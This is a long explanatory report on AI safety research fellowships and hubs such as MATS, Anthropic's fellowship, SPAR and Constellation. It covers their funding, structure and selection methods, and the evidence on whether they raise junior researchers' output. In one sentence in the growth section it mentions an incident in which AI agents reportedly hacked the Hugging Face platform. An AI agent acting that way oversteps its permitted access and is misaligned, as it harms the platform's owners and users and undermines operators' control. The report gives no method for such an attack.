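# AI safety research fellowships and hubs: do they raise the output of junior researchers?

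## What are AI safety fellowships and hubs, and who pays for them?

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually lasting ten weeks to six months, in which a junior researcher works on a project under a mentor (an established researcher who sets or supervises the work) and normally receives a stipend. A hub is a shared office where researchers from several organisations work side by side, and hubs often run fellowships. Philanthropic donors provide most of the funding for both.

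AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they become more capable. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to train systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to learn how it produces an output. Others test models for dangerous abilities or work on AI control, which means designing safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. AI governance is less technical and deals with laws, standards and institutions.

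In most sciences, people enter research through a PhD. Many people enter AI safety research without one, partly because so much of the work happens in companies and non-profits, and partly because much of it consists of experiments on language models, which a strong software engineer or physicist can learn to run without a doctorate. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells applicants to its fellowship that they need no PhD, prior machine-learning experience or published papers. At the launch, Anthropic said it had started the programme because many talented researchers and engineers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the academic and company pipelines, most of the programmes it lists also ask for neither a doctorate nor machine-learning publications.

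A doctorate also takes roughly four to six years. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of the field, reports that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. Anyone who shares that forecast has a reason not to spend those years on a doctorate.

### The kinds of programme

Introductory courses and bootcamps teach set material and do not expect original research. BlueDot Impact runs online courses for people new to the subject, and ML4Good runs short, intensive bootcamps. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) trains people in machine-learning engineering so that they can take technical roles in alignment, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.

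Part-time remote programmes give participants a project and a mentor while they keep their job or degree. The largest is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, says participants typically spend 5 to 20 hours a week on three-month projects. AI Safety Camp is similar, with small teams forming online around a project that a more experienced person has proposed.

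Residential fellowships require full-time, in-person work. MATS, the largest and best documented, is based mainly in Berkeley, California, with some fellows in London. Astra, also in Berkeley, lasts five months (Isaac O, *Astra Fellowship 2027*, 2026). LASR Labs and Pivotal operate in London, and ERA in Cambridge, England. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, runs seasonal fellowships in which participants carry out a governance project under expert guidance (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). Its winter 2026 UK cohort worked from January to April.

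AI companies have more recently started their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, and fellows choose from project ideas pitched by its staff. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026, to run from mid-September to early February. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and receive credits for using the company's models, but they get no access to its internal systems. They are offered desks at Constellation, a hub in Berkeley, rather than at OpenAI.

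Constellation is the larger of the two best-known hubs. In 2023, people from roughly 20 organisations used its office, including some of the funder's own staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. It was then a project of Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and is now an independent centre that runs the Astra fellowship and a programme for visiting researchers. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) plays a similar role in Britain. It is a registered charity and research centre that provides "infrastructural support for AI safety initiatives", according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*.

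Few people pass through only one of these programmes, so several can count the same person as a success. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected career histories from people in the field for *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). One person went from a university group to ERA's summer fellowship, then to GovAI's, and then applied for a job at Coefficient Giving. Another took a small grant to do safety research alongside a PhD, paused the PhD, did MATS in early 2023 and later founded Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

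### From 2018 to 2026

AI Safety Camp held its first edition in 2018, when there were few other organised ways into the field. MATS began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Bergal notes that its founders were full-time students at Stanford. The programme was first called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The pilot led to a full-scale programme within months. MATS's *Summer 2022* records 31 fellows and 7 mentors, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley.

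Three years later MATS's *Summer 2025* counted 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort so far. The number of fellows had roughly quadrupled since 2022 while the number of mentors had grown fourteenfold, so that a ratio of more than four fellows to a mentor fell to nearly one to one. (A count of mentors does not reveal how many hours each of them gives.)

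MATS is also moving from two fellowships a year to three. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads it, said MATS supported 100 fellows twice a year and planned to enlarge both cohorts to 120 and add a third in the autumn. MATS (2026) then opened applications for a ten-week autumn programme, from 28 September to 4 December, and described the move to three fellowships a year as permanent. The autumn programme has two new tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or build up the field instead of doing research themselves. In August 2026, MATS also began taking applications for a longer residency, which it says is for up to 30 people a year.

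The company programmes grew even faster, from a smaller base. Anthropic announced a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it reported a total of more than 200.

The steepest growth has been in remote mentoring. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, took over SPAR during that programme's fifth round. In its funding announcement, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications to the current round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. It attributes some of the new interest to public events, as applicants often mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Kairos also says that many of the additional applications are weaker, so the number of strong ones has risen more slowly than the total.

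One estimate from spring 2026 puts the number of people finishing research fellowships across the field that year at 2,000 to 2,500. The count is rough and depends on which programmes count as fellowships.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its older grant pages still use that name. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Those sums include laboratories and research grants as well as training. Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving works to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. MATS, Constellation, BlueDot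 and LISA were among its biggest grantees.

Grants vary widely in size. The sums below come from Good Ventures' list *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, Open Philanthropy's grants database, and figures that recipients have published, including those on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page.

| Recipient | What it runs | Amount | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | SPAR, support for university groups, workshops | $50 million over two years | 2026 | Kairos |
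| BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses | $25.6 million | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
| MATS | Residential fellowship | $20.0 million in four payments | May–September 2025 | MATS |
| Constellation | Hub, Astra fellowship | $16.75 million in two grants | after 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| PIBBSS | Summer fellowship | $1.69 million | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| LISA | Hub | $1.65 million | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
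| ARENA | Engineering bootcamp | $1.04 million | January 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| ML4Good | Bootcamps | $0.95 million | June 2025 | Good Ventures |

The new Kairos grant is more than fifty times as large as an earlier award of $886,285, which Open Philanthropy made to the organisation for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve by the time of the announcement, and it was aiming for eighteen by the end of the year.

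MATS, a large programme, relies heavily on one donor. That donor's four payments in the table make up about 96% of the cash donations listed in MATS's accounts for 2025. The donor gave about $4.0 million in 2024, so its support grew fivefold in a year, though a payment that arrives in one year may cover programmes in the next.

The other funders give much less to fellowships. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave MATS $289,000 in July 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's donors, puts the fund's 2025 total at about $35 million across 89 grants. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. It directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin projects around $350 million for 2026 by doubling the total for the first half of the year. The Long-Term Future Fund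 makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals, including the small grant that let Apollo's founder try safety research before MATS. Manifund is an open platform where donors and appointed grantmakers fund projects publicly. It distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, including $10,400 to MATS. According to the bulletin, many of its totals are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

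AI companies pay for their own fellowships and donate computing resources to other fellowships. MATS values a Google award from November 2025 at $100,000 and an OpenAI contribution from March 2026 at $120,000. Both amounts are small compared with MATS's cash income.

Coefficient Giving offers two reasons for increasing its spending so much and so quickly. Its AI and biosecurity lead thinks the people who took short timelines seriously are looking increasingly correct. The funder also expects a large influx of new philanthropic money, and argues that because organisations need time to hire and plan, a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Kairos adds that it now expects its most promising participants to start doing useful work within five to nine months. It used to assume this would take one to three years, and feared that was too slow.

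### The case for funding talent programmes

Julian Hazell had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy for two years when he argued for this kind of spending in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (Hazell, 2025). He writes that organisations in the field compete hard for a small pool of qualified people, and when they ask him for names, he often has fewer to offer than he would like. Meanwhile, many able people are trying to enter the field and failing. Hazell thinks this is because employers want someone who can contribute at once, while newcomers lack training, specialist knowledge, connections and a sense of the field. He argues that three months in a fellowship can give them enough of these to meet that standard, and he largely credits such a programme for his own start.

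From there the argument is about value for money. A few months' salary is cheap if it redirects a career. Nobody yet knows which research directions or policies will matter most, so funding capable people is safer than funding any particular project, because people can change direction as more becomes known. Former fellows also go on to train and mentor others, so the benefit compounds. Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution, though she adds that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and on whether people can really be persuaded.

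Readers of Hazell's post raised objections that its argument does not fully answer. Holly Elmore thought recruiting for Anthropic was harmful, which could make the return on the money negative. Michael Dickens accepted that Horizon, a policy fellowship Hazell recommends, picks talented people and places them well, but he doubted that they would use their positions to reduce the largest risks and wanted to judge them by what they publish. Trevor Levin, who has also recommended donating to Horizon, replied that publications are a poor measure of a talent programme. He would look at where participants end up shortly afterwards and how good they seem, though he conceded that little of the evidence on quality can be shared. Peter Drotos asked about the time applicants spend, since a programme that draws 5,000 applications also takes up the hours of those it rejects.

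Hazell's strongest evidence, a surge in applications at several fellowships, shows that people want places but reveals little about how a place helps them. To support his claim about cost-effectiveness, he would also need to show that their careers would have gone differently without the money.

### Counterfactuals and selection effects

Suppose a swimming club holds trials and admits the fastest children in town. The children it admits average 80 seconds over 100 metres at the trials and 72 seconds a year later, when the children it turned away average 90. The club could advertise an 18-second advantage.

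The club's effect is the difference between its swimmers' times after a year and the times the same children would have reached without it, which are the counterfactual. Without the club, they would still have grown, had lessons at school, and perhaps, being keen, joined another club. Suppose they would have reached 75 seconds. The club's effect is then 3 seconds. The other 15 seconds of the advantage are a selection effect, a difference that exists because the club chose faster children. Comparing the swimmers with their own earlier times would also overstate the club's effect, since they would have gained 5 of the 8 seconds anyway.

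A stopwatch gives the other numbers, but nobody observes the 75, so it has to be estimated, usually from similar children who did not join. Fellowships have the same problem as the club, because they choose people who already show promise and motivation and then report how those people do. A good record would be expected both from a programme that helps its fellows a great deal and from one that chooses well and helps them very little.

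Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, but acknowledges that it is harder to be sure how many would have done so anyway. It credits itself with a large fraction because it reaches people early, many of them had dealt with no other programme in the field, and it surveyed participants before and after its programmes. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the effect is above zero, but they do not establish its size.

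A programme can also bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had both a career grant from the funder and a GovAI fellowship. This person would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but became useful "much faster" because of the grant and fellowship. On that account, the programmes' effect is the work done in the time saved.

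## What does a fellow receive, and how is each part meant to help?

In the summer of 2026, MATS gave each fellow twelve weeks of full-time research, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals, travel and office space. Each fellow also had a research manager, a programme employee who helped plan and finish the work but did not direct the science. That autumn, MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks and set the computing budget at $8,000 a month, nearly twice the summer rate. For the winter of 2027, the stipend is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for twelve weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

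### From matching to extension

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with one research agenda and one or more mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer.

Fellows then need a project, and how much choice they have depends on the stream. In the summer 2026 "megastream", mentors shared an application form and often supervised together. It opened with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some of them before stating their preferences. MATS says that from the second week each fellow had a project, and the person who had pitched it became the main mentor. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction and the fellow decided how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor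 in MATS's autumn 2026 programme allowed almost any project within a few broad themes, if the mentor agreed it was useful and feasible. A good paper from the first two streams therefore partly reflects the mentor's choice of question.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two to three hours is not uncommon. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 fellows, the median fellow reported two hours of communication a week and the average was three. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so fellows do most of their work without their mentor.

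Research managers fill some of that gap. MATS used to offer optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers, with staff who did not usually meet the mentors. In autumn 2023, it tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow of one mentor, Ethan Perez, to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. Perez received the answers in a weekly report. He found the reports almost as useful as individual check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support that winter. The managers also hear about problems that mentors might miss, because a fellow who is stuck has a reason not to tell a mentor whose opinion affects whether they can stay on after the main programme.

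At the end of that winter, the median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10% and given them ten more productive hours. They would have accepted a $1,000 grant in place of all the meetings. The median mentor also estimated a 10% gain but put the value at $3,000. The fellows' two estimates are hard to reconcile, since ten hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week, full-time programme. Perhaps the managers made the other hours more useful, for example by getting fellows to drop a bad plan sooner, or perhaps the fellows were guessing. About 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have supported them better than the manager did, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

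Fellows have two deadlines. About halfway through, they submit a research plan. In winter 2023–24 this had to describe a risk from AI, explain how the research might reduce it and set out a project. Former fellows marked the plans. Many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications. At the end, fellows present their work to people from the field at a symposium. In 2023–24 they gave ten-minute talks, and more recently they have presented posters.

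Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend, housing and computing paid for. According to MATS (2026), the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. About 80% of those who apply are accepted, and about 75% of all fellows continue. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme, as it would if three quarters of them stayed for six months.

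Most fellows receive support for nine to fifteen months, so any count of their papers a year or two later reflects the effect of all that support. Comparing fellows who stayed with those who left is also a poor way to measure the value of the extension, because MATS chooses who stays partly by the quality of their work.

### How the other programmes differ

Anthropic pays the most, with a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, according to its job listing. That is about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026, although MATS also covered housing. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers $8,400 a month plus up to $15,000 a month for computing, which is about what Anthropic budgets for computing.

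LASR Labs is stricter about output and requires fellows to submit a paper. They spend the first week, "week 0", assessing a handful of possible projects, partly to practise judging which research is worth doing, and then work in teams for twelve weeks. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, ERA admits people first, then helps them develop their ideas and finds them mentors, which reverses the usual order. Pivotal resembles a shorter MATS. Fellows have about 25 peers and meet weekly with a mentor and a research manager. They can apply for an extension of up to six months, which around 90% of applicants in the last cohort received. The figure for Pivotal's stipend comes from a listing, Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026).

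The remote programmes offer supervision but not an income to live on. SPAR had more than 130 projects in spring 2026, all proposed by mentors. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for prospective project supervisors, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme, though SPAR can pay for computing. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it recruited project leads for 2026. Its projects also go beyond research output. It listed a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos about AI risk alongside work on detecting dangerous behaviour inside language models.

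| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Who chooses the project | Team or solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | Berkeley, London or remote | $15,000, housing, meals | Depends on the stream | Mostly solo |
| Astra, run by Constellation | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Host organisation pitches; fellow and mentor decide | Fellow with a mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week | Mentors pitch; fellow chooses | Fellow with a mentor |
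| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London, at LISA | £15,000, food, flights | Fellows state preferences; LASR matches them | Teams of 3–4 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London, at LISA | £8,000 | Fellow and a mentor they applied to | Fellow with a mentor |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, England | £10,000, meals at work | Fellow, with ERA's help | Fellow with a mentor |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | None | Mentor | Varies with the project |
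| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time | Online | None | Project lead | Team |

### What a hub adds

Several of these programmes rent or share space in a hub. Constellation has more than 300 visitors a week. Its *Astra Fellowship* lists benefits including shared daily meals, weekly seminars, workshops and conferences. Constellation's staff also help fellows find jobs or start organisations. LISA has housed small research organisations such as Apollo and Leap Labs alongside LASR, ARENA, Pivotal and the London part of MATS.

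In its founding announcement, LISA argued that researchers are less productive when they work alone. It said they lack, for example, someone to help install a software package, a colleague who will spend ten minutes criticising a new idea, and a room where people can discuss sensitive research. A hub can also take over some of the visa, payroll and grant-related legal work that takes up a small organisation's time. These examples are plausible, but LISA gave no measurement of how much more its residents produce.

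Both hubs are selective. Constellation hosts individuals and teams, and its main route for outsiders is the *Visiting Fellowship*, which lasts three to six months and is for people already working full-time on AI safety. The fellowship covers housing, travel and meals but pays no stipend. Constellation expects visitors in the office at least three days a week on average, and people can spend at most six months there in any two years.

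According to LISA's *Membership overview*, organisations can become members and reserve desks or private offices, while individuals who mainly work elsewhere can join as visiting members and book a place in the shared space. When it announced its opening, LISA planned to give long-term places mainly to people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. It charged them rates that depended on their circumstances and let some short-term visitors in free. Both hubs favour established people, so if those working there published many papers, that would partly be a selection effect.

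### Six ways a programme could raise output

The simplest part is a stipend, which lets someone leave a job or pause a degree to do research full-time. If paid time were most of the benefit, a grant of the same size would work almost as well as a fellowship, and people who already had funded research time would gain little. Output would also fall once the money ran out. The money was not decisive for some fellows, since 30% of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 said they would have come without a stipend.

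Supervision could help in two ways. A mentor may supply a better question than the fellow would have found, in which case the fellow's work should improve during the programme and return to its earlier standard afterwards. Or the mentor may teach the fellow how to choose questions and when to abandon them, in which case the improvement should last and appear in papers the mentor had no part in. Either way, fellows should do better when mentors give them more time. Alumni in the 2024 survey did report getting less from mentors who had very little time or less experience of mentoring, but this is evidence of how valuable the mentoring felt. Comparing the fellows' papers would not settle whether more mentoring time improves their work, because mentors choose their fellows. In winter 2023–24, some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3%.

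Peers can answer questions, criticise drafts and become co-authors. If peers matter, people who met as fellows should keep writing papers together, and those who attend in person should gain more than those who join remotely. MATS found some sign of this in winter 2023–24. The median fellow gained five people they could ask for professional advice and five potential collaborators, and remote fellows reported smaller gains. But only five of the 63 fellows were remote throughout, and they may have differed from the others from the start.

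A computing budget should matter a great deal to fellows who run experiments on large models and hardly at all to those who write about theory or policy. It should also lead fellows to use larger models and repeat their experiments more often. MATS increased its computing budget between summer and autumn 2026, but it also changed the programme's length and choice of tracks, so comparing the two programmes would not isolate the effect of the budget.

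A place on a selective programme is also a credential. An employer with hundreds of applications can take it as a sign that someone competent has already assessed the applicant. Fellows should therefore get more interviews and job offers even if their research, judged without names, is no better. The credential should help most when an applicant has few others, such as a degree from a well-known university or a publication. It should also lose value as thousands of people come to hold one.

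Finally, programmes introduce fellows to employers. Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join participating organisations. SPAR ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and MATS held a career fair with twelve organisations in winter 2023–24. If these introductions matter, a disproportionate share of fellows should end up at their mentors' organisations and at those that came to such events. Three months of working together also shows a mentor whether a fellow is worth hiring, which is useful to the employer even if the fellow has learned nothing.

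The credential and the introductions first help a fellow get a job. They raise research output only if that job gives the fellow more time, better colleagues or more resources than they would otherwise have had. Placement rates could therefore rise considerably with little change in research output.

### What fellows say helped

Fellows rate these programmes highly. MATS reports an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for a recent cohort, and Pivotal reports 8.8 for quality, though Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and "not the same as research impact". Questions about particular parts of a programme are more informative.

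MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 82% said their peers were either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said this of mentorship. In the same survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection listed. One respondent wrote that the greatest benefit was a better picture of the field, absorbed from seminars, other fellows and people at parties, and that it was hard to credit this to anyone in particular.

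Fellows who answered at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme rated mentorship higher. It was the most valuable element for 38% of them, and half of the rest chose their peers. The median fellow rated research managers, seminars and workshops each as a small portion of the programme's value, and the office as a significant portion. Peers may seem more important with hindsight because a mentor's help tapers off while friends from the cohort remain. But the cohorts were different and answered somewhat different questions, so the change in ranking is weak evidence of this.

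A later survey asked about the routes by which MATS had helped. An unsigned analysis of MATS data gives these counts from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
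| Other | 6 |

In the table's counts, alumni named skill more often than connections or credentials. The commentary beneath it has skill behind both, but the counts are the better guide. The commentary is still partly supported, because a stronger resume, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. One person could evidently give several answers, so those mentions came from fewer than 75 people. The form also offered three answers of this kind and only one for skill, which would tend to inflate the combined total.

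The 2024 survey gives a similar ranking. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% named research or technical skill and 38% named a record that employers could recognise. Neither survey can separate the effect of skill from that of the record, because people who get a job after a fellowship rarely know which one persuaded the employer. "Connections" is especially ambiguous, since it covers both the collaborator who improves a paper and the acquaintance who mentions a vacancy. People who benefited from MATS were probably also more likely to reply.

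### What they complain about

Many complaints are about mentors who had too little time. One remote fellow in winter 2023–24 did the project mostly alone, with only one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end. Another liked the freedom but wished the mentor had known more than the outline of the project. A third took too long to realise that the mentor wanted code and had no interest in discussing the larger question.

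Others objected to the programme's demands. One alumnus in the 2024 survey thought the research proposal and a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. In winter 2023–24, MATS ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, and more than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. An experienced researcher working alone saw little need for a research manager. Eight of the 56 fellows who answered a question about work-life balance found the programme too much work. Many people in that cohort lived and worked on the same site.

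When MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed their careers, many said no, but some described drawbacks. One had strained relations with a PhD supervisor by leaving temporarily to work on something unrelated. Another might have become a better engineer by staying in a job with harder technical problems. A third felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward and lost interest in it for a time.

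The programme also left some needs unmet. At the end of winter 2023–24, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, and fellows worried more about funding than they had at the start. Of the alumni surveyed in 2024, 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators, which many of them had valued most, and 39% wanted job recommendations.

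## How are fellows chosen, and does selection predict who does well?

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% and says programmes like its own accept 1–5%. Part-time remote programmes can expand more cheaply and are easier to get into. SPAR accepted about 18% in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag, a blogger who applied to seven programmes and wrote about each.

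These acceptance rates are a better measure of demand for places than of fellows' quality. MATS's two rates and its cohort sizes imply that applications grew from roughly 90 in summer 2022 to roughly 2,300 three years later, but we can't tell from them how many of the additional applicants were strong. People also apply to several programmes at once, so one person can lower the acceptance rate at all of them. Mentors' ratings of their fellows are a more direct measure of quality. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, dated 10 May 2026, the average rating stayed at about 7 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. This is no evidence that more competition has brought better fellows, though fellows may have improved if mentors raised their standards as the field grew.

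### The MATS process in summer 2026

Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, although the last cohort under this system also had some central review. For summer 2026, MATS centralised the early stages of selection and relied heavily on language models to run them.

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out the about one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then marked the remaining applications against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the marks into a composite score and planned to send roughly the top 600 people to the mentors. According to the analysis's count in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 people reached that stage. This total includes the other tracks and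 some people MATS advanced outside the ranking.

In the third stage, applicants chose streams. Mentors read the applications, gave some applicants interviews or work tests, and ranked those they wanted. MATS made offers to two thirds of the ranked applicants and waitlisted the rest.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
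| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |
| Waitlisted | 63 | 2.9% |

Nearly two thirds of applicants therefore dropped out before the mentors' stage. MATS has since added more tests before that stage. For winter 2027, all applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test, and those on the empirical track had to pass one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to streams.

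### How the composite score works

The composite has three parts: research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Technical execution is itself a weighted average:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 for research experience that directly matches the streams an applicant wants, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one.

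The real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses marks out of 100 for convenience. An applicant from an adjacent field might get 80 for research skills, which counts as 68. Marks of 70 for machine learning, 60 for software and 90 for mathematics give 35 + 18 + 18 = 71 for technical execution. With 60 for soft skills, the applicant's composite is 34 + 24.85 + 9 = 67.85.

The relevance factor has a large effect. The same person would score 73.85 with directly relevant research and 57.85 with research in a distant field. A perfect mark in mathematics would add only 0.7 points, because mathematics makes up 7% of the total. The formula therefore favours people whose research is already close to AI safety, who may also be the most likely to enter the field without a fellowship.

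### Predicting whom the mentors want

The analysis measures prediction mainly by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom the mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.0.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants. That figure is partly circular, because MATS used the score to decide whose applications the mentors would see. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68. Mentors ranked 3 of the roughly 55 people in this group from the bottom fifth of scores, compared with 97 of 337 from the top fifth.

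Other information added little to the composite. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the coding test raised the AUC by 0.01. The largest gain, 0.05, came from the first part of a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, but this gain could have been chance. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reported that mentors ranked 47% of the people with the top grade on this test and 12% of those with the lowest. The grades had almost no relationship to the composite, so the two seem to measure different things.

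MATS also flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the research-taste test for misusing AI. It forbids applicants to use language models in any part of an application unless a test explicitly allows it. The flagged applicants' average score was almost identical to that of people with the top grade, and streams still ranked three of the flagged applicants.

### Predicting how fellows perform

A mentor's choice is only a prediction of who will do well. For summer 2026, the closest thing to an independent check is a five-hour work test that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for the megastream's applicants. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 (uncertainty range −0.17 to 0.26) between the composite and the test results of 87 people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank people in the same order. The megastream rejected 80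 of these people after the test, yet other streams ranked 29% of them. A rejection by one group of mentors evidently does not mean that others would consider that person weak.

Earlier cohorts allow a comparison with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. MATS numbers its cohorts, and summer 2026 was 10.0. The table combines figures from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, on the coding test, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, on applications as a whole.

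| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

Applicants with higher coding scores were considerably more likely to get in, but fellows with higher scores did not get better ratings. In a cohort of about 70 fellows, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.24 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so one cohort alone is weak evidence. Three consecutive cohorts without a positive result make a strong relationship among fellows improbable.

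The last column covers the coding test, education and experience together. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it also includes reviewers' marks for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. Even 34% leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the true figure is probably lower, because with at least seven features and only 67 fellows, random numbers would explain about a tenth of the variance by chance.

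The ratings also have weaknesses. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, from skill in the field to commitment to the mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in those scores. According to the analysis, this is due to a halo effect, in which mentors who like a fellow's work score that fellow higher on everything. Mentors also rated people they had picked themselves. If two mentors would give the same fellow different marks, no application form could predict the ratings well, even one that was good at identifying able researchers.

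### Why a useful test can look useless

Everyone with a rating had already got into MATS, which creates a problem called range restriction. Suppose the swimming club from the first section admitted only children with trial times between 78 and 82 seconds. A year later, those times would be little help in predicting which member was fastest, even though the trial would still have been a good way to separate members from children who needed 95 seconds.

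Selecting on several qualities at once makes this worse. Suppose a programme marks coding and research judgement out of 10 each and admits people with a total of 14 or more. Three of its fellows score 10 for coding and 4 for judgement, 7 for both, and 4 for coding and 10 for judgement. The weakest coder got in only because of exceptional judgement. If performance depends equally on both skills, all three do equally well, so their coding marks don't predict who does better, even though coding matters as much as judgement.

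Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, used computer simulations to study this in graduate admissions. Critics of the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools have used, had pointed to successful scientists with low scores. Small showed that we should expect such cases if academic performance depends on several things. The correlations among students depend as much on how the university chose them as on what causes success among all applicants.

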